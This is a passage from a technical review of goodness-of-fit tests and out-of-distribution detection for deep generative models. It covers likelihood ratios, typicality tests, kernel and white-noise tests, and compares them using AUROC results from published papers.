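By Wilks' theorem, if the model is true, the total (minus twice the log-ratio) follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. Lyons explains that the theorem applies when one hypothesis is a special case of the other, there are enough data, and the extra parameters are well defined and away from the limits of their allowed ranges. The exact-fit model has three free parameters, one for each bin, and the model under test has none, which gives three degrees of freedom. A total of 3.91 then has a P-value of 0.27, so the counts agree acceptably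 with the model. Counts of 40, 30 and 30 would give a total of 24.8 and a P-value of about 0.00002.

The denominator supplies the standard of comparison that the raw likelihood lacks. In both of Lyons's counting experiments, the count equals its expected value, so the fit could not be better and the ratio is exactly 1, even though the raw probabilities differ.

Unbinned data have no such denominator. A model that fits each event exactly would put an infinitely narrow spike on it, and its likelihood would be infinite. Narrowing the bins does not help either. Suppose N events all fall in different bins of width δ, and the model expects N events in total. An occupied bin has n = 1 and μ = Np(x)δ, where p(x) is the model's density there. The sum then becomes

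−2 ln L − 2N ln(Nδ),

which is the raw log-likelihood multiplied by −2, plus a constant. Bins of equal width in a different variable would give a different ranking. Very fine binning therefore brings back the flat alternative, and Wilks' theorem no longer applies because the bins contain too few events.

### Tests that learn the alternative

A compromise is to allow the rival some flexibility, but not enough to put a spike on every event. Neyman proposed an early version, which *Comparison of different goodness-of-fit tests* describes. The analyst first maps the data to a variable z that is uniform between 0 and 1 if the model is true. The rivals are smooth distortions of this uniform density, proportional to exp(θ₁π₁(z) + … + θ_kπ_k(z)), where the π's are Legendre polynomials, a standard family of increasingly wavy curves. The likelihood ratio leads to the statistic

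(1/n) Σᵢ [Σⱼ πᵢ(zⱼ)]²,

which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom if the model is true.

This test detects the sample that the maximised likelihood fails to detect. Suppose the model is an exponential with a known mean of 2, and all 100 decays occur at t = 2. Every z is then 0.632, and with k = 2 the statistic is 99, far above the 5% threshold of 6.0. The user has to choose k, and the test has little power against distortions that vary too rapidly for the chosen polynomials to approximate.

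D'Agnolo and Wulzer (2018), in *Learning New Physics from a Machine*, replaced the polynomials with a neural network. Their method, the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM), looks for departures from known physics without specifying the new phenomenon. Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, use a faster version built from Gaussian bumps, or kernels. It works as follows:

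1. The analyst draws a large reference sample from the model under test and collects the data to compare with it.
2. A classifier learns to separate the two samples. Its output f(x) estimates the logarithm of the data's density divided by the reference density.
3. The analyst computes twice the log-likelihood ratio between the learned density, e^f times the reference, and the reference itself.
4. The analyst repeats the procedure on many data sets drawn from the reference and counts how often they give a statistic at least as large.

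The test scores the classifier on its own training data, so the score partly reflects random fluctuations that the classifier has fitted. The same happens with the simulated data sets, so the comparison in step 4 accounts for it. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) points out that a likelihood ratio is the natural statistic for such a test, though not a natural way to assess a classifier.

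The method needs only samples from the model, not its density, so researchers can use it to check generative models. Cappelli and colleagues trained normalizing flows on mixtures of three Gaussians and reported discrepancies as Z-scores, the equivalent number of standard deviations for a Gaussian. In four dimensions, the median Z-score fell from 9.88 for a flow trained on 100,000 points to 1.93 for one trained on 500,000. They also tested FlowSim, a flow-based simulator of particle jets described by 16 quantities. Its median Z-score was 0.34 with 5,000 simulated jets, 3.82 with 50,000 and 11.82 with 200,000. The largest scores are extrapolated from a chi-squared curve fitted to the results of only 200 simulated data sets per null distribution, and the team does not yet know why that curve fits so well.

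A test that has to learn the alternative from data is less powerful than a likelihood ratio that uses the true alternative. Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025), in *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, measured the smallest distortion that each of several tests could detect. For 20,000 points from a correlated Gaussian in 20 dimensions, they shifted each coordinate's mean by a random amount up to some limit. The New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM) detected the shifts at the 5% level once the limit reached about 0.054, while five other two-sample tests needed 0.070 to 0.084. A likelihood ratio that used the true shifted density needed only 0.011. NPLM usually ranked first or second, but each NPLM test took 4.4 seconds, compared with at most 0.23 for the others. Grossi and colleagues stress that none of the tests is guaranteed to be the most powerful against every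 alternative.

A powerful test has a different problem, because no fitted model is exactly right. Suppose an analyst estimates the mean of a standard Gaussian from 1,000 draws, with a typical error of 0.032. A test on 100,000 new draws can measure the mean to within about 0.0032, so it will usually reject the fitted model even though the Gaussian form is correct. *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* (Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues, 2026) shows that any goodness-of-fit test with enough power will eventually reject the fitted model.

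They address this by letting the model's parameters vary within their statistical uncertainty before measuring how much the learned distortions improve the fit. In a two-dimensional example, they fitted mixtures of Gaussians to 100,000 points. The unadjusted test gave median P-values near 0.5 with up to about 10,000 test points, but close to zero with 100,000. The adjusted test remained reliable with 200,000, provided they calibrated it by repeatedly refitting the mixture to simulated data. For normalizing flows, they tried to estimate the uncertainty with an ensemble, but the correction was inadequate for large test samples. The method also covers only random error in the fit, so it should still reject a model with the wrong form.

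These tests need a large sample from a single source. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) notes that fundamental physics is one of the few fields with samples from a meaningful true distribution. Someone who has to judge a single image cannot learn the alternative density from it, so they must choose one in advance.

### A background model as the denominator

In 2019, two groups proposed denominators for deep generative models. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied how to identify bacteria from DNA. A classifier trained on known bacteria will also receive sequences from unknown ones, which it should not assign to a known class. The team trained a network to predict each DNA letter from the letters before it, using ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. Its likelihood barely separated new sequences of these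 classes from those of 60 classes discovered after the start of 2016 (AUROC 0.626). The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C, which varies widely among bacteria and can be similar in unrelated ones.

Ren and colleagues assume that an input has a background part, such as the overall mix of letters, and an independent part that is characteristic of the training classes. The likelihood is then the product of the two parts' likelihoods, and a second model that captures only the background can cancel the first factor. Their algorithm has four steps:

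1. Train a model on the ordinary data.
2. Corrupt a copy of the data by replacing each letter or pixel value, with a fixed probability, by a random one.
3. Train a second model of the same design on the corrupted copy, optionally with a penalty on large weights.
4. Subtract the second model's log-likelihood from the first's, and flag inputs with a low result.

The AUROCs below are for the version with the weight penalty. The image models are PixelCNN++ networks.

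| Ordinary data | Foreign data | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The ratio reverses both image failures. It improves the DNA result less, but still beats an ensemble of 20 classifiers, which scored 0.695. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a similar ensemble scored 0.946, slightly better than the ratio, though classifiers need labelled training data.

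It is hard to choose how much to corrupt the data, because a denominator that suits one kind of foreign image can fail on another. Ren and colleagues tuned this on a separate set of foreign inputs. For FashionMNIST they used NotMNIST, a collection of letters in different typefaces, and AUROCs on it ranged from 0.358 to 0.798 depending on the settings. They also tried tuning without real foreign data, using FashionMNIST images with 2% of their pixels altered. The resulting settings gave AUROCs of 0.989 on the altered images and 0.958 on MNIST, but only 0.414 on NotMNIST, which is worse than guessing.

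### A compressor as the denominator

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, by Joan Serrà and colleagues, uses an ordinary lossless image compressor instead of a second network. A compressor that encodes an image in L bits acts like a probability model that gives the image a probability of 2^(−L), since short codes for some images require longer codes for others. The score is

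S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

with both terms in bits per dimension, and a high score marks an input as foreign. Suppose a training photograph costs 3.4 bits under the model and 4.4 when compressed, while a simple unfamiliar image costs 2.4 and 2.5. The photograph scores −1.0 and the simple image −0.1. The score correctly marks the simple image as more foreign, although the model gives it the higher likelihood.

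Serrà and colleagues trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and used a compressor called FLIF. These are their AUROCs:

| Images tested | Glow likelihood | Glow S | PixelCNN++ likelihood | PixelCNN++ S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
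| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works well for SVHN but poorly for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain photographs of similar complexity to CIFAR-10. Some of their classes also overlap with those of CIFAR-10, so parts of them are not really foreign. The last row suggests that the Glow results are somewhat too favourable. Serrà and colleagues compared foreign images with the training images, and Glow's S gives an AUROC of 0.618 even when new CIFAR-10 images replace the foreign ones, which makes the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 less impressive.

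The result can also depend on the compressor. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, S had an AUROC of 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. The method has no settings to tune, but choosing a compressor amounts to choosing the alternative distribution.

### Why no denominator works for everything

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that this dependence is unavoidable. Any detector that gives each input a single score does no better than guessing on some foreign distributions, unless the score almost always identifies the exact input. This holds even if the detector uses perfect knowledge of the ordinary distribution P.

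The proof constructs such a distribution by grouping all inputs that receive the same score, then moving probability within each group without changing the group's total. The resulting distribution Q differs from P but produces the same distribution of scores. Any rule based on the score therefore rejects the same fraction of inputs from P as from Q, and the AUROC is 0.5.

When P is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and the score is its log-density, the groups of equally scored points are circles around the centre. Moving every point along its circle to the diagonal line x₁ = x₂ leaves its density under P unchanged. Density scoring therefore cannot distinguish the new points from ordinary ones, although the difference is obvious in a plot. Distance from the diagonal would detect the new points perfectly, but that score cannot detect other distributions, such as those produced by sliding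 ordinary points parallel to the diagonal.

The theorem concerns decisions about one input at a time. A large sample from the diagonal would be easy to identify, and a test such as NPLM could learn the difference. A detector given only one input needs assumptions about the foreign distributions.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examine which assumptions allow an algorithm that sees only ordinary data to bring its error as close to zero as desired by collecting enough examples. Assuming that ordinary and foreign inputs never coincide is not enough, because any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between them. That assumption becomes enough if one of the two distributions has a density with a known degree of smoothness. A known minimum distance between ordinary and foreign inputs is also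 enough, because the algorithm can accept every point within that distance of a training example, where no foreign input can be. In high dimensions, however, covering the ordinary data closely enough may take an impractical number of examples.

The denominator of a likelihood ratio is an assumption about how foreign inputs are distributed. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath note that a ratio is optimal when its denominator is the true foreign distribution, but loses power against other distributions. Suppose the ordinary data follow a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. The table compares the AUROC of the raw density, whose denominator is flat, with that of a ratio whose denominator is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5.

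| Standard deviation of the foreign data | Flat denominator | Narrow Gaussian denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Both Gaussians have the same centre as the ordinary data, so the narrow denominator exactly reverses the ranking. This corrects the failure on narrow data but creates an equal failure on wide data.

An analyst who is unsure which kind of departure to expect can average several candidate distributions and use the average as the denominator. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) describes a neural goodness-of-fit test for medical risk models that works on this principle. Its developers trained the network on departures drawn from a stated distribution, so at best it can match the most powerful test against the average of those departures. A test designed for a single departure named in advance is more powerful against that departure.

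## Two-sided tests and the wrong distributions that pass them

Some researchers use a two-sided test, which rejects unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones and doesn't require them to name an alternative distribution. Such a test can catch simple images, which get past density scoring because their likelihoods are too high. It would also reject Lyons's sample, in which every observation is at the mean of a Gaussian. But it accepts any wrong distribution whose likelihoods fall near the value expected under the model.

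Heinrich gives an example with no free parameters. The model is an exponential with a known mean of 1, so −ln L for N decays is the sum of the decay times. If the data are exponential, this statistic has mean N and variance N. If the data instead come from the triangular density 1 − |t − 1| on 0 ≤ t ≤ 2, the statistic still has mean N, but its variance is only N/6.

With 100 decays, the standard deviation of the statistic is 10 for exponential data and 4.1 for triangular data. A test that accepts values between about 80.4 and 119.6 passes 95% of exponential samples. A triangular sample fails only if its statistic is more than 4.8 standard deviations from the mean, which happens less than twice in a million samples. A narrower band, from 93.3 to 106.7, passes half of the exponential samples and 90% of the triangular ones. More data would not help, because both standard deviations grow at the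 same rate.

Statisticians call this defect test bias, meaning that some wrong distribution passes the test more often than the right one. In this example, the triangular distribution has an entropy of 0.5 nats and a KL divergence of 0.5 nats from the model. These add up to 1 nat, the exponential's entropy, so the average scores match exactly. Heinrich's explanation is that the test implicitly compares the model with a flat alternative. Both kinds of data are equally far from flat on average, but the triangular data fluctuate less.

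The Gaussian with known width and unknown mean has the same problem, even though its P-value is valid. For 100 observations and a width of 1, the statistic is the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean, which follows a chi-squared distribution with 99 degrees of freedom. A value well below 99 is as bad a sign as one well above it, unlike in Pearson's test, where a smaller value always means a better fit. The central 95% of the distribution runs from 73.4 to 128.4. The test checks only the variance, and a uniform distribution between −1.73 and 1.73 also has a variance of 1. About 99.7% of samples from that distribution give a statistic within this range.

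### The typical set

Two-sided tests for deep generative models usually rely on the typical set, a concept from information theory. A sequence of N independent draws from a density p is typical if

|−(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) − entropy of p| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small margin. By the law of large numbers, nearly all long sequences are typical.

Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never fall near its point of highest density. In 3,072 dimensions, the density of a standard Gaussian falls with distance r from the centre as e^(−r²/2), but the volume of a thin shell at that distance grows as r³⁰⁷¹. Their product peaks at r = √3071, or about 55.4, which is close to the square root of the dimension. About 95% of samples lie between 54.0 and 56.8 from the centre. The log-density at the centre is 1,536 nats above the average for samples, whose log-densities have a standard deviation of only 39 nats.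 If the centre is a uniformly grey image, that image has the highest density, but the Gaussian will almost never generate anything like it.

A two-sided test detects the narrower Gaussian that density scoring misses. Points drawn from a Gaussian with a 10% smaller standard deviation score, on average, 292 nats above the mean for ordinary points. That gap is more than seven standard deviations of the ordinary scores, so the test rejects nearly all of the narrower Gaussian's points.

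### The typicality test

In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the same effect explains the high likelihoods of unfamiliar images. Their Glow network trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything resembling house numbers, despite their high likelihoods. They proposed a goodness-of-fit test for a batch of M images:

1. Estimate the model's entropy by averaging the negative log-likelihood over the training images.
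2. Draw 50 batches of M images, with replacement, from held-out images.
3. For each batch, measure the distance between its average negative log-likelihood and the entropy estimate.
4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances, and flag any new batch that exceeds it.

Step 2 uses held-out images to account for overfitting, since a network usually scores its training images slightly too well. The table gives the percentage of foreign batches that the test rejected when the model was Glow. The test wrongly rejected at most 2% of batches from the training source.

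| Training images | Foreign images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The two-sided test corrects the best-known failure, but it works reliably only on batches. Averaging M independent scores divides their standard deviation by √M. If foreign images score one standard deviation away from the average for ordinary images, a two-sided test with a 1% false alarm rate detects about 6% of them singly, 72% of batches of 10 and 99% of batches of 25. These figures assume that every image in the batch is foreign. One foreign image in a batch of ten shifts the average only a tenth as much as ten would.

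The result also depends on how step 1 estimates the entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues tried using the network's own samples, which is closer to the definition. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and batches of 25, that version detected none of the NotMNIST batches, while the version based on training images detected all of them. The successful test therefore measures distance from the training data's average score, not from the model's true entropy.

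### Test bias in deep models

The most serious failures occur when out-of-distribution and in-distribution images have nearly the same likelihoods. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST and batches of 25 images, the typicality test rejected 1% of NotMNIST batches and 5% of FashionMNIST batches. The difference is small compared with the variation between repeated runs, but the test rejected NotMNIST less often at all three batch sizes. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of likelihoods and not just the average, also rejected only 1% of the NotMNIST batches. A kernel two-sample test, which uses more than the likelihood, rejected all of them.

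A clearer case is a Glow trained on CelebA, whose likelihoods for celebrity faces and CIFAR images peak at nearly the same value. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the expected value than that of held-out faces. Any threshold strict enough to reject the CIFAR images would also reject the genuine faces, so the test is biased for this deep model.

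The cause differs slightly from that in Heinrich's example, where the triangular data have exactly the right average and pass more often because they vary less. For the CelebA network, the average of the genuine test images differs from the training average. The threshold has to allow for that difference however large the batch is, so foreign images whose average is closer to the training average can pass.

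Bomatter and colleagues found a deep-learning counterpart of the triangular case when they scored single images with a continuous flow trained on CIFAR-10. With CelebA as the out-of-distribution set, the raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.496 and the typicality score had one of 0.421. They explain that typicality can fail when the two sets of likelihoods overlap heavily, particularly if the out-of-distribution likelihoods are more concentrated. A typicality score for Heinrich's samples of 100 decays would have an AUROC of about 0.25.

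### One input as many observations

Typical sets are defined for long sequences, but a detector often receives one image. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) uses the typicality test with M = 1 and calls this the most difficult scenario. *SCOPED* (2025), a paper on detection with diffusion models, also applies the definition to sequences of length one.

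Nalisnick and colleagues justify this by treating the coordinates of one input as the sequence. If the density is a product of separate densities for each coordinate, the log-likelihood is a sum of independent terms, and the law of large numbers applies. For the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the average negative log-density per coordinate is 1.419 nats, with a standard deviation of only 0.013 across samples. One point provides as much information about this average as 3,072 separate draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian.

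The argument fails when all the coordinates share a common influence. Suppose that half of all ordinary inputs come from the standard Gaussian and half from a Gaussian twice as wide. The first half average 1.42 nats per coordinate and the second half 2.11. The entropy is therefore 1.77, and no ordinary input scores near it. Inputs from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.3 score almost exactly 1.77, so the typicality test ranks all these foreign inputs as more typical than any ordinary one, even though the model is perfect and the dimension is high.

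Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the known results on concentration cover only special cases, such as log-concave densities like the Gaussian and sequences whose statistical behaviour stays the same along their length. Neither case describes photographs in general. CIFAR-10, for example, contains both plain and busy pictures, so its likelihoods vary widely. Bomatter and colleagues found that the images their typicality score ranked as most foreign were CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds, not house numbers.

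A partial remedy is to flag inputs whose likelihoods are rare in the training data, whether or not they are far from the average. Morningstar and colleagues do this for several statistics of the model at once, by estimating how often each value occurs. In the two-Gaussian example, this method would flag the foreign inputs, because no ordinary input scores 1.77. The method does not help when foreign images have values that are common in the training data, and it had an AUROC of 0.432 in Bomatter and colleagues' test of CIFAR-10 against CelebA.

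### Whether the typical set is the right set

The typical set is usually chosen because it holds nearly all the probability in a small part of the space. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath question this choice because many other sets do the same.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath consider a long series of tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The single most probable outcome is all heads, which the typical set excludes because typical sequences have close to 75% heads. For 100 tosses, all heads has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻¹³, while any particular sequence with 75 heads has a probability of 3.8 × 10⁻²⁵. Replacing one such sequence in the typical set with all heads gives a set of the same size that holds more probability, but a test based on the new set would classify all heads as in-distribution and the removed sequence as out-of-distribution. The only special property of the typical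 set is that its members are almost equally probable, and Zhang et al. see no reason why detection should require that.

Like a likelihood ratio, the typicality test depends on an assumption about the alternative, but in the typicality test this assumption is unstated. A run of 100 heads suggests a broken coin, whereas the removed sequence suggests nothing in particular. This is a good reason to reject the run, but it relies on a view of what a faulty source would produce. Typicality also changes with the choice of coordinates, as Le Lan and Dinh proved. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) concludes that typicality has very similar pathologies to density.

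### Testing the coordinates for structure

A test can examine more than the average score if it treats one input as many observations. Wang and colleagues first convert an image into a sequence of residuals. An autoregressive network predicts each pixel value, and the residual is the actual value minus the prediction, divided by its standard deviation. For ordinary images and correct predictions, the residuals are white noise, meaning they have equal variance and are uncorrelated. This condition is weaker than independence and requires the network to predict only the average correctly, not the whole density.

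Their statistic adds up the squared correlations ρ between residuals at various separations l and multiplies the sum by the number of values:

Q = d Σ ρ_l².

If the residuals are independent, Q is close to the number of separations included. In a small colour photograph, a correlation of 0.1 at one separation would add about 31 to Q.

Wang and colleagues construct a foreign source that the typicality test cannot detect. The first two residuals are the coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius √2, and every later pair repeats them. The average square is always exactly 1, so the sequence matches the typicality test's target perfectly, which white noise does not. The white-noise test rejects the sequence immediately, because each residual equals the one two places earlier.

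The next table gives their AUROCs for single images. All the scores come from autoregressive networks, and the ratio's denominator comes from an image compressor, as Serrà and colleagues proposed.

| Ordinary images | Foreign images | Likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | Ratio | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
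| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The white-noise test has the best average rank but is not the best in every row. In the first row, the out-of-distribution images score too low, so a two-sided test adds only false alarms by also rejecting high scores.

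Wang and colleagues found the same failure and remedy without a deep network, by fitting a single multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10. With SVHN as the out-of-distribution set, the AUROC was 0.02 for the Gaussian's likelihood, 0.76 for the two-sided version and 0.95 for the white-noise test. Simple correlations between pixels are therefore enough to tell these two data sets apart, so a high AUROC on this pair is poor evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects. The AUROC of the white-noise test with the autoregressive network fell to 0.58 when the out-of-distribution images came from CIFAR-100 classes unlike any in CIFAR-10.

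Bomatter and colleagues apply a similar idea to normalizing flows. A perfect flow maps ordinary images to standard Gaussian noise, so the 3,072 coordinates of one mapped image should look like 3,072 independent draws. An earlier method checked only the mapped point's distance from the centre. In Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, that method detected 35% of SVHN batches at M = 25, and the typicality test detected 100%.

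Bomatter and colleagues instead use two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the distribution of the coordinates with a Gaussian. The second statistic is the standard deviation of the coordinates' power spectrum divided by the spectrum's mean, which is 1 for white noise and higher when the coordinates contain a repeating pattern. Their score is whichever result is more extreme compared with those for held-out images.

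With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this score had an AUROC of 0.946 against SVHN, compared with 0.790 for typicality, and 0.671 against CelebA, compared with 0.421. Its weakness is that it still depends on how well the flow was trained. Large plain backgrounds remain visible in the mapped image even when the picture comes from CIFAR-10, so the test wrongly flags some ordinary pictures.

### Comparing whole samples

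Physicists usually have many events from one source, so they can compare the sample with simulated events from the fitted model. Williams (2010), in *How good are your fits?*, tested several ways of doing this without binning the data. One method pools the real and simulated events and finds each event's nearest neighbours. If both samples have the same distribution and size, about half of an event's neighbours come from its own sample. A higher share indicates that the distributions differ.

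This method easily detects Heinrich's triangular data. In a large pooled sample of exponential and triangular decays, the expected share is about 0.62. With 1,000 decays of each kind and ten neighbours per decay, the standard deviation is about 0.005, so the expected share is more than 20 standard deviations above one half. The method uses the positions of the decays, whereas the likelihood depends only on their average.

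The energy test, which Aslan and Zech describe in *A new class of binning-free, multivariate goodness-of-fit tests*, computes a statistic from the distances between observed and simulated points, weighted by a function the analyst chooses. With a Gaussian weighting it is closely related to Pearson's chi-squared test, but it needs no bins and is more powerful in most of their applications. To obtain a P-value, Williams shuffles the labels "data" and "simulation" many times, recomputes the statistic each time, and counts how often it exceeds the original value.

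Williams tried the methods on simulated decays of one particle into three, described by two variables. One kind of wrong model lacked a component responsible for 10% of the decays, confined to a small region, and a second kind lacked a component responsible for 1%, spread over the whole range. With 1,000 decays, the binned chi-squared test rejected an estimated 67% of the first kind and 11% of the second. Williams judged the energy test excellent at detecting both kinds, and the nearest-neighbour test excellent at detecting the first but fairly poor at detecting the second.

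A test based on a smoothed estimate of the density did worse. With 100 events it rejected none of the fitted models, including the wrong ones, because their parameters had been adjusted to the same events. No method is best in every situation, as *Multivariate Goodness of Fit Procedures for Unbinned Data* (2011) also concludes.

These methods rely on distances and lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Williams advises testing them by simulation before using them in more than four dimensions, so raw distances between photographs with 3,072 values are unlikely to work well.

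### Kernel tests and the Stein discrepancy

Kernel tests compare samples using a chosen measure of similarity, called a kernel, instead of raw distance. The maximum mean discrepancy, the two-sample test that detected NotMNIST, searches a family of functions defined by the kernel for the one whose average differs most between the samples. Nalisnick and colleagues built their kernel from the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to each pixel. Two images with the same likelihood can have very different gradients, so the test uses information that the likelihood doesn't contain.

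The kernel Stein discrepancy needs no reference sample. *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit* (2016) describes it as the largest discrepancy over a class of functions constructed to average zero under the model. In one dimension, such functions have the form

f′(t) + f(t) × (derivative of ln p(t)),

for any smooth f that behaves suitably at the boundaries. For the exponential with mean 1, the derivative of ln p is −1, and f must be zero at t = 0. Choosing f = t gives 1 − t, which averages zero for exponential and triangular data alike. This is the likelihood test again. Choosing f = t² gives 2t − t², which averages zero for exponential data but 0.83 for triangular data. Searching over many functions finds the discrepancy that the likelihood misses.

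The method also works for models whose densities are known only up to a constant factor, because that factor disappears from the derivative of the log density. *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation* (2016) presents this as a main advantage for complex models. The usual version compares every pair of observations, so its running time grows with the square of the sample size. *A Linear-Time Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2017) reports that a simple shortcut whose running time grows only in proportion to the sample size has much less power.

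Kernel tests also fail to detect some wrong distributions. The table, from experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, shows the percentage of batches rejected at M = 25 for networks trained on FashionMNIST.

| Test | PixelCNN: MNIST | PixelCNN: NotMNIST | Glow: MNIST | Glow: NotMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 100% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 59% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
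| Kernel Stein discrepancy | 70% | 99% | 76% | 0% |

The Stein test detected almost every NotMNIST batch with one network and none with the other. Its success depends on the model and kernel as well as the data.

### Likelihoods that depend on the batch

Another approach makes each image's score depend on the other images in its batch. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) studies a flow that assigns nearly identical likelihoods to FashionMNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. No test based only on the likelihoods of individual images can separate such sets well.

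Their networks contain batch normalization, which rescales internal values by their mean and variance. Researchers normally compute likelihoods with averages of these stored during training, but Song and colleagues used the mean and variance of the current batch. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this changed the score of CIFAR-10 batches only from 3.48 to 3.51 bits per dimension, but it raised the score of SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, from 2.44 to 11.10. A higher score means a lower likelihood, so the SVHN images went from more likely than the CIFAR-10 images to far less likely.

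### Many likelihoods from one model

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* replaces the single likelihood with the values at many nodes of a probabilistic circuit, a network that builds a distribution by multiplying and averaging simpler ones. Each internal node gives the probability of some subset of the variables, and the last node gives the likelihood of the whole input. The method averages each node's value over the batch and measures how far the list of averages is from the list expected under the model. The circuit's structure allows the expected list to be calculated exactly, so the method needs no held-out data.

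The experiments used five tabular datasets and treated one class as in-distribution and each of the others as out-of-distribution. The table gives the percentage of batches rejected at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%.

| Batch size | Node list: foreign | Node list: ordinary | Typicality: foreign | Typicality: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.7% | 11.9% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 6.5% | 35.2% | 4.8% |
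| 100 | 98.7% | 8.6% | 60.8% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 17.8% | 85.1% | 75.3% |

For single inputs the list is no better than guessing, but for batches of ten it detects twice as many out-of-distribution batches as the typicality test does. It can still miss a wrong distribution that gives every selected node the right average, just as the triangular data give the likelihood the right average. Fewer wrong distributions pass when the test checks more averages.

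The last row shows the opposite problem. With batches of 1,000 inputs, the typicality test rejects three quarters of the ordinary batches because it has enough data to detect small errors in the circuit itself. The node list rejects fewer ordinary batches on tabular data, but on full-size images of handwritten digits it rejected 82.3% of ordinary batches of the same size.

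## Faulty estimate or faulty principle

The typicality test rejects large batches of ordinary data when the model's density is slightly wrong. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that errors in learned densities also explain the best-known failures of density scoring, including the high likelihoods that networks trained on CIFAR-10 assign to SVHN's house numbers. On this view, density scoring is sound in principle. Le Lan and Dinh argue that the principle itself is faulty because it can fail even with a perfect density.

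### The argument from disjoint supports

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability or density. The case for estimation error has three steps:

1. Nobody would draw a house number from the true distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many draws, so the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap.
2. The true CIFAR-10 density is therefore zero on every SVHN image, and density scoring with a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.
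3. Trained networks often have AUROCs below 0.1 on this pair, so their densities must be wrong on SVHN.

The second and third steps follow from the first. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath concede that the first step can't be tested, but they defend it indirectly by arguing that the opposite assumption has two implausible consequences.

No detector can be perfect if the supports of the two distributions overlap, because some inputs could have come from either. This is a weak objection, since the unavoidable error may be negligible. If one SVHN image in a billion could also come from CIFAR-10, a detector that accepts exactly the images that could come from CIFAR-10 would miss only one SVHN image in a billion.

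The other is that a wrong model can detect foreign inputs better than the true density p. If the foreign inputs have density q, a model with density proportional to p/q ranks inputs by their likelihood ratio, which is the best possible ranking. The team showed a milder version with two networks. They treated a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, so that they knew its density exactly, and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 images drawn from it. The smaller network fitted new draws worse than the true density did, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45, but separated them from CelebA's faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96. This is awkward for anyone who wants to rely on density, but it can happen whenever distributions overlap, so it gives no reason to think that photographs and house numbers don't overlap.

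### How small an error is enough

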